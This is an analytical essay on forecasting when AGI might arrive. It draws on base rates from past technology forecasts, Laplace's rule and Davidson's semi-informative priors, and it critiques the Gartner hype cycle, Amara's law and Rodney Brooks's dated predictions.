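Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess, was for years the standard example of something computers could not do. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut guessed that it might take a hundred years for a program to beat the best human players. Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, said in 2014 that it might take ten years. His estimate was sensible because his program still needed a four-stone head start to beat a professional. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol four games to one. DeepMind had combined the older search methods with neural networks and much more computing power. In late 2014 researchers had published networks that could predict experts' moves, so people who followed the research closely had about a year's warning.

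### What people could have seen in advance

For most of these technologies, people could measure progress, such as by the price of a solar panel, the cost of sequencing a genome or the strength of a Go program. Their developers could also run many trials quickly. DeepMind's program could play thousands of games in the time a fusion team needs to plan one experiment. Funding often followed early results, as when governments began to fund fission research after 1938, though much of the funding for the vaccines came before the results.

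These features are less helpful than they look. Any five successes will have something in common, so the test is whether the failures lacked it. Fusion had an excellent measure of progress, the triple product, which improved for decades without producing a power plant. Blockchain had quick trials, since developers could test their software every day. Quick trials do separate the early arrivals from fusion, but they would not have helped anyone forecast fission. Before 1938 there was no trend to extend, and the only basis for a forecast was a mechanism that Szilard had imagined and kept secret.

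Where a curve did exist, forecasters could have used it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They put themselves at each date in the past, used only the data available then, and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Their model says that the logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, changes each year by a steady amount *μ* plus a random shock *n*:

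*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

The forecast simply extends the average change over the last *m* years. It can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, and because a few years of data give only a rough estimate of *μ*. In the basic version of the model, the expected squared error *τ* years ahead, measured in units of the technology's usual yearly variation, is:

((*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3)) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

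With five past changes, this gives 2.4 for a forecast one year ahead and 60 for one ten years ahead. The typical error is the square root of these figures, so it is five times as large at ten years as at one. A trend therefore justifies forecasting a range of outcomes that widens with time. Farmer and Lafond used a refined version of this calculation to estimate about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

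The largest surprises come from the technologies whose costs fall fastest, because faster declines were generally harder to predict. DNA sequencing had the steepest decline in the data, at about 57% a year, and also the most erratic.

Energy analysts had such curves for solar power but often did not extend them. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) forecast solar prices with Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. It assumed that production would keep growing exponentially, while most of the literature expected growth to slow because sunshine is intermittent and storage was expensive. Those were reasonable inside-view arguments, but they led people to expect too little. Some of that caution remains in climate research. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compared its trend-based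 forecasts with scenarios in a United Nations database and found that 85% of the scenarios' solar costs were above its median forecast. For wind, the scenarios and forecasts agreed well.

Farmer and Lafond's sample also has a selection problem. They started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that were not clearly improving. A forecaster in 1960 would not have known which ones those would be. One of them was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They note that for decades, experts' forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three.

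### How large sets of forecasts scored

A few researchers have scored whole collections of technology forecasts, including the dull ones that nobody remembers.

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviews 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called very likely by 2000 in a list published in 1967. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scores forecasts from many sources and looks for what made them accurate. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study for Open Philanthropy, uses forecasts made at least ten years ahead, taken from 16 documents. Only some of these forecasts are about technology, and the rest cover subjects such as population and the economy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year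 Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collects predictions about 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel.

| Study | Forecasts | Counted as correct if | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | Judged good, and arrived by 2000 | Under 50% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Close to the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, of which 128 on technology | Close to the predicted date | 35% overall, 37% on technology |
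| Kott and Perconti | 81 | Available by 2020, at least as a tested prototype | 76% |

The spread from 14% to 76% is partly due to the scoring rules. Fye and Mullins allowed an error of up to 30% of the interval between the forecast and its target date, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Suppose someone wrote in 1996 that armies would have robot scouts by 2020, and the robots appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that forecast as correct, but under the 30% rule it would be a miss because the robots came too early. Kott and Perconti also gave partial credit and removed the forecasters' caveats. Their ten judges were all civilian employees of the US Army.

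The 30% rule is more useful for judging an AGI date. Under that rule, even ordinary technology forecasts come true near their predicted date only about a third of the time.

#### Early, late or never

Fye and Mullins both found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, which seems to contradict the past-hype argument's assumption that predictions err towards optimism. But an error in years can only be calculated for events that happened. Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's main analysis, about 36% came true near their date, another 20% came true well before or after it, and the remaining 44% had no recorded arrival. Leaving out that 44% makes the forecasts look more balanced than they were, since many of the missing events were either very late or never going to happen.

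The expert forecasts show this most clearly. Of 58 forecasts based on expert judgement, ten (17%) came true near their date, slightly worse than the 21% that Mullins calculated for a random guess. Mullins still concluded that every method beat guessing, but the statistical test only failed to show that the experts were worse, which is a much weaker finding. The experts were too optimistic about whether events would happen, as only 19 of those they predicted had a recorded arrival, but these 19 came on average about six years *earlier* than predicted. Nearly all of these forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study, so they are poor evidence about experts in general. In Fye and colleagues' larger set, by contrast, experts were best at predicting whether an event would occur, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

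The studies also differ on long horizons. In Fye's data, accuracy fell sharply beyond ten years. Mullins found no decline, with 34% correct at ten years and 37% at more than twenty. The 30% rule may hide some of the difficulty of long forecasts, because it allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one. But Fye and colleagues used the same rule and found a decline, so the choice of documents must also matter.

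Researchers agree more about which technologies are predictable. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, and suggested that steady trends in cost and capability were already visible in 1967. The forecasts that Kott and Perconti assessed scored 87% on technologies for gathering and processing information, against 65% on weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye and colleagues also found computers and robots easier to forecast than other technologies.

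This advantage does not clearly extend to AGI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner et al., 2020) observes that most attempts to forecast AI have done badly, and suggests that the targets were too vague to measure. It names chess as the exception. In their 1995 AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a computer would overtake the world champion in 1997. Herbert Simon's earlier prediction of the same event was off by 30 years. Russell and Norvig did better because they had three decades of ratings and were predicting only two years ahead.

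### What a fair sample would need

A sceptic can fairly object that fission, solar power, sequencing, vaccines and Go were also picked by outcome. They were chosen because they came early, just as fusion was chosen because it is late. Combining five chosen successes with five chosen failures gives a rate of 50%, but that rate only reflects how many examples of each kind the author included.

The early cases still show that experts are not always too optimistic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, made a slightly stronger claim in the discussion of *Failures in technology forecasting*. If history contains only about 100 technologies as important as nuclear weapons and aircraft, and those two surprised almost everyone, then at least 2% of important technologies arrive that way. This is a useful minimum, though it depends on who writes the list and how surprised people really were.

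To get an actual rate, researchers would have to choose the sources before looking at any results, take every dated forecast from them, and decide in advance what counts as arrival. They would need to include dismissals, such as Bohr's doubts about atomic energy, because those are forecasts too. And they could not count broken promises separately if they failed for the same reason, as the early AI programs did.

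A sample of past forecasts would still miss technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, since an army can lose a war to a weapon it failed to foresee. Finding such cases requires a second sample, built by choosing important inventions and checking what experts expected a few years before each one. Kokotajlo suggested using a collection of abrupt technological jumps that AI Impacts had compiled for another purpose. That collection would show how often major advances surprise people, but not how often promised technologies fail to arrive, because it includes only technologies that did.

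Mullins's 128 technology forecasts are closer to a fair sample for judging promises, because Open Philanthropy chose the documents for their rigour and relevance. But Mullins could verify only 57% of the usable forecasts, and the rest may have turned out differently. The forecasts are also an imperfect guide to AGI because many were about modest improvements, such as better spacecraft components, while AGI would be a new kind of machine with enormous economic effects.

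## Turning a reference class into a probability

No list of past technologies matches AGI closely, but a forecaster can still work out a probability from imperfect lists. The steps are:

1. Define the outcome and its deadline.
2. List the past cases in each plausible reference class.
3. Count the successes.
4. Adjust the success rates for small samples.
5. Weight the classes by how well they fit.
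6. Update the weights on evidence about the case at hand.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster wants to know in December 2026 whether anyone will build AGI by the end of 2036. The counts and weights in this example are illustrative.

The forecaster adopts the strict definition from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey and scores past cases against the ten-year deadline. A technology that its developers promised within ten years but delivered after thirty therefore counts as a failure, even though it worked.

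Class A consists of technologies that nobody had built when their developers promised them within ten years. The forecaster finds 20, of which 2 arrived on time. Class B consists of technologies that already had a long measured record of improvement when their developers promised a further milestone within ten years. The forecaster finds 10, of which 6 reached the milestone on time. A case like fusion, whose triple product rose for decades, would be among class B's four failures.

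The raw success rates are 10% and 60%, but a few cases can easily give a misleading rate. Forecasters often adjust for this with *Laplace's rule of succession*, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. After *S* successes in *T* cases, the estimated chance that the next case succeeds is:

(*S* + 1)/(*T* + 2)

Laplace’s rule is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real cases, as *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) explains. The estimate is therefore never exactly 0% or 100%, and the imaginary cases matter less as the real ones accumulate. Class A gives 3/22, or about 14%, and class B gives 7/12, or about 58%.

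The forecaster now has to decide which rate applies to AGI. Suppose they think it 70% likely that class A is the right comparison and 30% likely that class B is. The forecast is the weighted average:

0.70 × 3/22 + 0.30 × 7/12 ≈ 27%

Finally, the forecaster finds evidence that would be five times as likely if AI belonged in class B as if it belonged in class A, such as years of steady progress on a wide range of tasks. This figure of five is the *likelihood ratio*. The odds on class B were 30 to 70, and multiplying them by five makes them 150 to 70, so class B's weight rises to 150/220, or about 68%. The forecast rises with it:

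| | Class A | Class B | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 2 of 20 | 6 of 10 | |
| Rate under Laplace's rule | 14% | 58% | |
| Weight at first | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Weight after the evidence | 32% | 68% | 44% |

The forecast depends mostly on the weights. Using the raw rates would have changed the first forecast only from 27% to 25%, and finding a third success in class A would have raised it to 30%. But if two people agreed on every historical fact, and one put 90% on class A while the other put 90% on class B, the first would start at 18% and the second at 54%.

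Sometimes the choice of class hardly matters. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter from a forecasting course, estimates the chance that Joe Biden would still be president in November 2024. Presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, or 84%. Excluding those who left office earlier in their terms than the point Biden had already reached gave 92%. Death rates for people of his age gave about 85%, and adding up the separate risks of death, assassination and resignation gave 84%. In the AGI example, the two classes give estimates as far apart as 14% and 58%, so anyone who reports the average should report both figures too.

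### What Laplace's rule cannot fix

If a critic counts fusion, nanotechnology and blockchain as three failures out of three, Laplace's rule gives the next technology a 1/5, or 20%, chance of success. This is more sensible than the raw success rate of zero, but it is still not a usable base rate, because the critic chose all three cases for having failed.

The rule also assumes that each case is separate evidence. Suppose ten of class A's failures were AI projects that all failed because computers were too slow. Counting them as one failure leaves 2 successes in 11 cases, which raises the estimate from 14% to 23%.

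With no cases, the rule gives 50%. The course chapter points out that this is odd, since it would have given the first US president a 50% chance of resigning. It recommends starting from the estimate for a broader class instead. For technology, a forecaster might use the finding that roughly a third of past forecasts came true near their predicted date. Starting at a third instead of a half would lower class A's estimate only from 14% to 12%, because the class has 20 real cases and the starting estimate counts as only two imaginary ones. For the critic's three failures, the same change lowers the estimate from 20% to 13%.

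Another difficulty arises when the evidence is a stretch of time and not a list of cases. Sevilla and Erdil imagine a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. If a seismologist treats the decade as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance of another decade without an earthquake. If a colleague treats it as ten trials of a year each, the answer is 52%, and it approaches 50% as the periods get shorter. To avoid this, they recommend a formula that does not depend on how anyone divides up the time. If an event has not happened in *T* years, the chance that it will not happen in the next *t* years is:

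*T*/(*T* + *t*)

They warn that this still puts the first success too early when there are good reasons to think it will take a long time.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) considered what someone should believe about when AGI would arrive if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. He defined AGI as programs that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Once a year, this person would hear how much research and computing power had gone into AI, and whether anyone had built AGI. They would know nothing about how the systems worked or what they could do.

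AI research had gone 64 years without producing AGI by 2020, so Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of success by 2036. Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Someone in 1956 could have known that ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly.

Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a *first-trial probability*, the chance that the first year of effort would succeed. The result is a *semi-informative prior*, a starting estimate that uses some general knowledge about technology but nothing about the details of AI. As Epoch AI, a research group, explains in its guide to the method, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and *n* years have failed, then in the standard version of the model the chance of success within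 the next *k* years is:

*k*/(*N* + *n* + *k* − 1)

Davidson looked for a reasonable value of 1/*N* in four reference classes:

| Reference class | What it suggests for the first year | How relevant Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; perhaps 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic view | Most |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly |
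| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The conjectures had the best data, because researchers had measured how long they stayed open, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. For the class that seemed most relevant, Davidson used a list of 11 scientific and technological achievements that took a median of 75 years. The list included only successes, so Davidson tried to correct for the selection by choosing a more cautious figure. Davidson used the second class to check the method. If scientists are pursuing ten transformative technologies and each has a high yearly chance of success, the model will predict several revolutions every few decades, which does not match history.

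Davidson combined the classes by judgement and settled on 1/300, with a plausible range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He called all the arguments fairly weak and thought others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

With a starting yearly chance of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. Without any failures, it would have been 16/315, or 5.1%. Sixty-four years without AGI therefore lower the forecast by less than one percentage point, because somebody who thought the yearly chance was 1/300 never expected success by 2020. To get the forecast down to 1.5%, a skeptic has to start at 1/1000, which means believing in 1956 that AGI would probably take about a thousand years. That belief may be defensible, but it needs a separate argument because the failures since 1956 are very little evidence for it.

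The failures count more against high starting probabilities. Davidson tried giving equal initial weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. By 2020 the weight on 1/10 had fallen from a third to about 7%, since AGI should have arrived long before if it were right. This cut the forecast for 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%. The reweighting is the same operation as moving weight between classes A and B, with the lack of AGI as the evidence.

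#### Choosing what counts as a trial

Counting calendar years as trials treats 1960 and 2020 equally, although far more people were working on AI in 2020. Davidson instead counted each 1% increase in the total years of work ever done by AI researchers as a trial. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year over two decades, while the US research workforce as a whole had grown by an average of 4.3% a year since 1930. AI was therefore getting more trials per year than a typical field, and the central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%.

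A third option was to count each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. This gave about 15%, because computing was getting cheaper and companies were spending much more on it. Davidson averaged a cautious assumption, that the largest training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, with an aggressive one of $100 billion. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, which already exceeded the cautious assumption.

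For the final estimate, Davidson gave each of these units an initial weight of 30%, reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and updated the weights to account for the failures to develop AGI so far. This produced a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible produced probabilities from 1% to 18% for 2036.

A constant chance of success is unrealistic, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson also tested models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early decades, but after about 50 years their estimates were within a factor of two of the simple model's. This agreement depends on not knowing how many steps remain. Someone who knows that most of them are finished, or that most are not, has better information than the model uses.

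#### How an XPT team used the figures

One of the XPT teams quoted Davidson's results as 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. The team got these figures from a summary of several forecasting methods by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. In the rationale that Hadshar reproduces, the team called Karnofsky's own, higher estimates "very thoughtful numbers" and listed Davidson's results as one of the inputs.

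Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, listed the 8% under the burden of proof, as a reason not to be too surprised if transformative AI came soon, rather than as a forecast. It is the probability a person should assign before learning anything about what AI systems can do. The same table included a survey of AI researchers, which implied about 20% by 2036 and 50% by 2060. It also included a model comparing AI training with the human brain, which gave more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055. Karnofsky's own estimates were above 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

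The figure also goes out of date. When Davidson assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025, the estimate for 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%, because that assumption removed five of the remaining years. Faster growth in computing power would push it back up. A forecaster using the method in 2026 should rerun it with current inputs.

### Matching the class to the question

In a 2025 essay, the superforecaster Malcolm Murray gave a 60% chance that AI would match the best people at digital cognitive tasks by 2030, but only a 10% chance that the US economy would grow by 19% in a single year. The gap between his forecasts suggests that "AI timelines" covers more than one question and needs more than one reference class.

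The two forecasts need different reference classes. The first needs earlier digital tasks on which people measured AI's performance, and how long AI took to match the best humans at them. The second needs years of economic growth. The US has never had a year of 19% growth in official figures, which go back to 1930. The closest was 1942, when the economy grew by about 18.9% as the country mobilised for war. Under Sevilla and Erdil's formula, 95 years without such growth imply about a 5% chance of seeing it in the next five years, half of Murray's 10%.

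The forecasts are also consistent with each other. Even if AI matched the best people by 2030, Murray's figures imply at most a one-in-six chance of such growth, since 10% is a sixth of 60%. Companies would still have to adopt the systems, and much of the economy is physical work. The XPT superforecasters likewise thought AGI by 2070 more likely than a year of very fast world growth.

Murray is an unusual generalist because he works full-time on AI risk. Good Judgment's *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray* reports that he qualified as a superforecaster in the third season of Tetlock's tournament. In the interview, he said the AI pioneers of the 1950s had expected to solve AGI in a summer, although their funding proposal promised only a significant advance. He also cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because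 AI would replace them within five years. Ten years later, AI could do only a small part of the job better than people. Murray concluded that forecasters should start from a base rate and then consider what might change it. He knew about past hype and still forecast 60% by 2030.

### Common errors

Many forecasters never say which cases are in their reference class. The forecasting course gives an extreme example from the 2016 US election, an article that placed Donald Trump among candidates who were good with the media but "could never be president". No such candidate had ever won, so the base rate was 0%, which the writer raised to 3% because of Trump's strong polling. The class was defined by the outcome it was supposed to predict, and the class of "overhyped technologies" has the same flaw.

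A base rate without an end date is almost meaningless. Suppose eight more of class A's 20 technologies eventually arrived, but took up to 30 years. The estimated success rate is 14% over ten years and 50% over thirty, so a skeptic and an enthusiast could both cite the same list. Comparing forecasts for different dates can also reveal mistakes. In the XPT's follow-up survey, the median expert gave a 16% chance that world economic growth would reach 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 10% chance by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the later figure should be at least as high.

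Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. In the worked example, a striking result multiplied the odds on class B by five. If the forecaster then reads an article about the same result and multiplies by five again, the forecast rises from 44% to 55% without any new information. Davidson warned of a subtler version, in which someone whose yearly estimate already allows for the rapid growth of AI research raises it again by switching to trials based on researchers' work.

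Skeptics make this mistake when they take a low base rate from past promises and then cut it further because company leaders exaggerate. The developers in class A also had investors to impress, and their exaggeration is one reason only 2 of their 20 promises came true on time. Halving the 14% to 7% would count exaggeration twice, unless there is evidence that AI leaders exaggerate more than those developers did.

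## Using the hype cycle and Amara's law to judge timing

Many people who compare AI with earlier technologies rely on a familiar pattern instead of counting cases. In this pattern, a new technology attracts too much excitement, disappoints people and then quietly succeeds. The best-known versions are a chart, Gartner's hype cycle, and a saying, Amara's law. Neither helps much in choosing between AGI in 2030 and AGI in 2060, although both seem to show where AI stands and what comes next.

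### What Gartner's chart measures

Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, introduced the hype cycle in 1995. The curve rises to a sharp peak, drops, and then climbs slowly until it levels off. It has five phases:

1. *Innovation Trigger*: a breakthrough or product launch gets people talking.
2. *Peak of Inflated Expectations*: more people use the technology, but there is still more excitement than proof.
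3. *Trough of Disillusionment*: early users report poor performance and low returns.
4. *Slope of Enlightenment*: some users see benefits, and others learn how to adapt the technology to their needs.
5. *Plateau of Productivity*: the technology becomes mainstream.

The vertical axis of the hype cycle measures expectations, according to Gartner's *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), the Chinese edition of its AI chart. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, labelled the axis "visibility" and noted that companies keep improving their products during the trough. A technology can therefore slide down the chart while its capabilities improve.

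A technology's position on the hype cycle is a consensus judgment by Gartner's analysts. Early in the cycle they rely mainly on the amount of hype, and later they give more weight to maturity and adoption. The same technology can have different positions in different markets. In 2003 Linden and Fenn suggested that speech recognition might be on the slope in call centres but still in the trough on desktop computers.

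Gartner placed generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, as follows:

| Year | Placement |
|---|---|
| 2023 | At the peak |
| 2024 | Past the peak |
| 2025 | In the trough |
| 2026 | Applications such as coding assistants on the slope; none of 30 generative AI technologies on the plateau |

The 2026 entry comes from Digital Today's description of a separate chart for generative AI. The reasons for the 2025 placement were mostly about customers. BigDATAwire (2025) reported that only 43% of organisations thought their data was ready for AI and fewer than half had formal policies for managing it. Gartner (2026) reported that by October 2026 companies worried more about reliability and returns than about what the models could do. Only 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, and Gartner expected companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of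 2027. As with business blockchains, these are reasons to expect slow adoption rather than a later date for AGI.

Generative AI also fits the curve badly. Linden and Fenn wrote that when a technology starts up the slope, often well under 5% of its potential users have adopted it. But 23% of US adults said they had used ChatGPT by February 2024, before generative AI had reached the trough. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, a 2025 report from a European think tank, gives that figure and reports that ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users. Gartner could fairly reply that its charts are about companies, which adopt technology more slowly than individuals.

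### How often technologies follow the curve

Linden and Fenn argued that most technologies follow the hype cycle because human attitudes stay the same even when the technology changes. They listed many exceptions. "Fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, skip the peak and the trough. "Ghost" technologies work but attract too few users, and other technologies become extinct before they reach the plateau. "Phoenix" technologies go through enthusiasm and disillusionment repeatedly, and one of their examples was artificial intelligence.

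The model has so many exceptions that almost any history fits it. A forecaster who read in 2003 that AI was a phoenix would have learned that interest in AI had risen and fallen before, but not which rise would last.

Michael Mullany of the venture capital firm Icon Ventures compared Gartner's hype cycle charts with what happened, in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Icon Ventures said the main yearly chart's predictions had held up "Not that well". Of the more than 200 technologies featured on that chart since 1995, only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, had appeared early and then moved through the phases roughly in order. More than 50 appeared for a single year and never returned.

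When a technology disappears from Gartner's chart, that is weak evidence that it failed, because the chart has limited space and Gartner sometimes renames or merges categories. The chart has also missed successes. The writer David Gerard points out that smartphones first appeared in 2006 on the "slope of enlightenment", apparently without having been at the "peak of inflated expectations". He also traces the idea of the hype cycle to an earlier magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who admitted that he had not quantified his observation.

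*The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through excitement and then disappointment before reaching widespread use. Many others succeed without a slump. Of those that do slump, about six in ten never recover.

Academic researchers have reached similar conclusions. Harro van Lente, Charlotte Spitters and Alexander Peine compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors in 2013 and found that hype patterns varied a lot. Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert reviewed the research on the hype cycle model in 2016 and found inconsistencies in both the theory and the evidence.

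If *The Economist* is right, a 40% chance of recovery was a reasonable starting point for people who saw generative AI in the trough in 2025. They had no good reason to assume either that the slope came next or that the technology was finished. These estimates are about widespread use, so they can't be turned into a probability of AGI by some year.

### Amara's law

Roy Amara, a president of the Institute for the Future in California, is usually credited with saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The attribution is uncertain. In *Robotics*, a set of slides for a talk, Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who promised to score his own predictions every year, credited a very similar remark to the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke.

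Brooks (2017) gave GPS as an example. The US military began launching GPS satellites in 1978 to help it drop bombs accurately. It first used them in combat in 1991 and did not generally accept their value until the early 2000s, after nearly cancelling the programme several times. GPS now guides aircraft and helps synchronise the electrical grid, uses that its designers never considered.

The law amounts to a claim that people expect too much of a technology for some number of years, *T*, and too little after that. It doesn't specify *T*, which was more than 20 years for GPS, or when to start counting. In 2026, AI was about 70 years old counting from the Dartmouth workshop, but only four counting from ChatGPT. A skeptic can therefore say that AI is still in the short run and that AGI by 2030 is an overestimate, while an enthusiast can say that the long run has arrived and that the skeptic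 is underestimating AI's long-run effects, as Amara described. Brooks remarked that optimists and pessimists can each read the law their own way.

Some versions of the saying include years. In 1965 the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider quoted a maxim that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. Bill Gates later used two years and ten. By either standard, Musk's "next year" was too optimistic, but someone who doubted in 2026 that AI would change much by 2036 was probably too pessimistic. Nobody derived these numbers from data, though. The law's claim that people overestimate short-term change also fails for solar power, whose growth the International Energy Agency underestimated even over a few years.

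The law is just as flexible when people apply it to the past. In 2017 Brooks listed blockchain among the technologies that had disappointed people at first and then slowly won their confidence, beyond the original expectations. By August 2026, his *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* used it as an example of dead hype: "Pretty much gone now". Bitcoin and stablecoins were still in use, so both descriptions are partly right, and the law doesn't help us choose between them.

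### Brooks's dated predictions

In his 2017 essay, Brooks argued that people were overestimating AI for the third time, after the 1960s and the 1980s, and would probably underestimate it in the long term. "The question is how long is the long term," he wrote. He answered on 1 January 2018 with dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. He used "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", which meant not before 2050.

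| Prediction | Brooks's date | What had happened by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models became famous in 2023 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo served five at the end of 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
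| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one kind |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major city | Not before 2032 | Waymo offered something very close in San Francisco by 2024 |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | 2022 to 2026 | Both companies had paused their flights |

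Observers have mostly been impressed by Brooks's predictions. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) judged that they had held up very well. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, agreed and added that he had been slightly too optimistic overall. He compared his record with 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. The dates for 18 of them had passed, and by his reading none of those had come true.

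In the latest scoring, in July 2026, Brooks (2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*) marked seven predictions as settled before their dates and left 19 open, the earliest due in 2030. He counted six of the seven, all "no earlier than" dates, as correct. The seventh was his failed prediction of weekly space tourism.

Brooks's record is good, but the form of his predictions makes it look better than it is. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the technology arrives early, so it counts as correct even if the technology never arrives. Of his 18 predictions about cars, 15 had a "no earlier than" date, and only one also gave a date by which something would happen. Someone who simply expected every new technology to be late would have scored well. The predictions were still informative in 2018, when executives were promising robotaxis within a few years, and Brooks deserves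 credit for publishing them.

His most important miss is the driverless taxi. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for 2032 at the earliest. He created a new category for it, "hemming and hawing", instead of scoring it as a miss. The category covers achievements that resemble a prediction but differ from what companies had promised. He reasoned that Waymo's cars call on remote staff when they get stuck and do not always stop where the passenger wants. Those differences are real, but he introduced the category seven years after making the predictions. In July 2026 he also relaxed the same requirement when he scored his prediction about 50 cities, which he got right by either standard. By the relaxed standard, the prediction for 2032 was about eight years too pessimistic.

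The prediction about the next big thing in AI matters more for timelines, and it was partly right. Brooks got the date right and correctly guessed that researchers had already published the key idea. But he had predicted something beyond deep learning, and language models are a form of deep learning, as he explains in the 2026 scorecard. He had also expected the popular press to report by 2020 that the deep learning era was over. He admits that he had no idea what the next big thing would be, and at the start of 2023 he still thought it might combine neural networks with older, rule-based methods.

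Brooks has also given warnings without dates. In January 2024 he suggested that another AI winter might be around the corner, but Gartner still called AI investment strong in October 2026. A year after that warning, Brooks wrote that the world was "not on the verge" of eliminating coding as a job or replacing scientists with AI. Nobody can score these statements the way they can score his 2018 predictions, because phrases like "on the verge" could mean one year or ten.

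None of Brooks's 2018 predictions gives a date for AGI. The closest are that a robot will seem as intelligent as a dog no earlier than 2048, and that one will understand people as a six-year-old does no earlier than 2050. His record is strongest on how long companies take to deploy machines in the physical world, where he has decades of experience, so it supports later dates for robots more than for software.

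In his 2026 essay on time scales, he separates these questions. He writes that new research ideas take 10 to 20 years to produce a solid laboratory demonstration, that software typically takes another 20 years or more to reach wide use, and that technologies need more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. He accepts that a laboratory success can lead to a "gold rush" with major improvements every six months. When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, he replied that thinking so was the "this time is different" mistake.

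That reply argues purely from past hype, and ChatGPT's growth to 400 million weekly users in little more than two years is strong evidence against it. Brooks could answer that chatting with a program is much easier than reorganising a business around it, and the low share of companies using AI agents supports him. Neither fact establishes how close researchers were to AGI.

### A crash is different from a technical failure

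When people call AI "hype", they may mean that share prices are too high, that the public expects too much, or that the systems can't do what their makers claim. CFG's researchers found no shared meaning of "AI hype" in the literature or their interviews. They concluded that the industry had some features of a bubble, including inflated company valuations, but had also made real technical breakthroughs.

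| What might be too high | How to check it | What a fall would show |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Market values, funding rounds | Investors expect less profit or want to take less risk |
| Expectations | Surveys, news coverage, Gartner's charts | People are less excited |
| Claims about capability | Tests of what the systems can do | The technology is worse than people thought |

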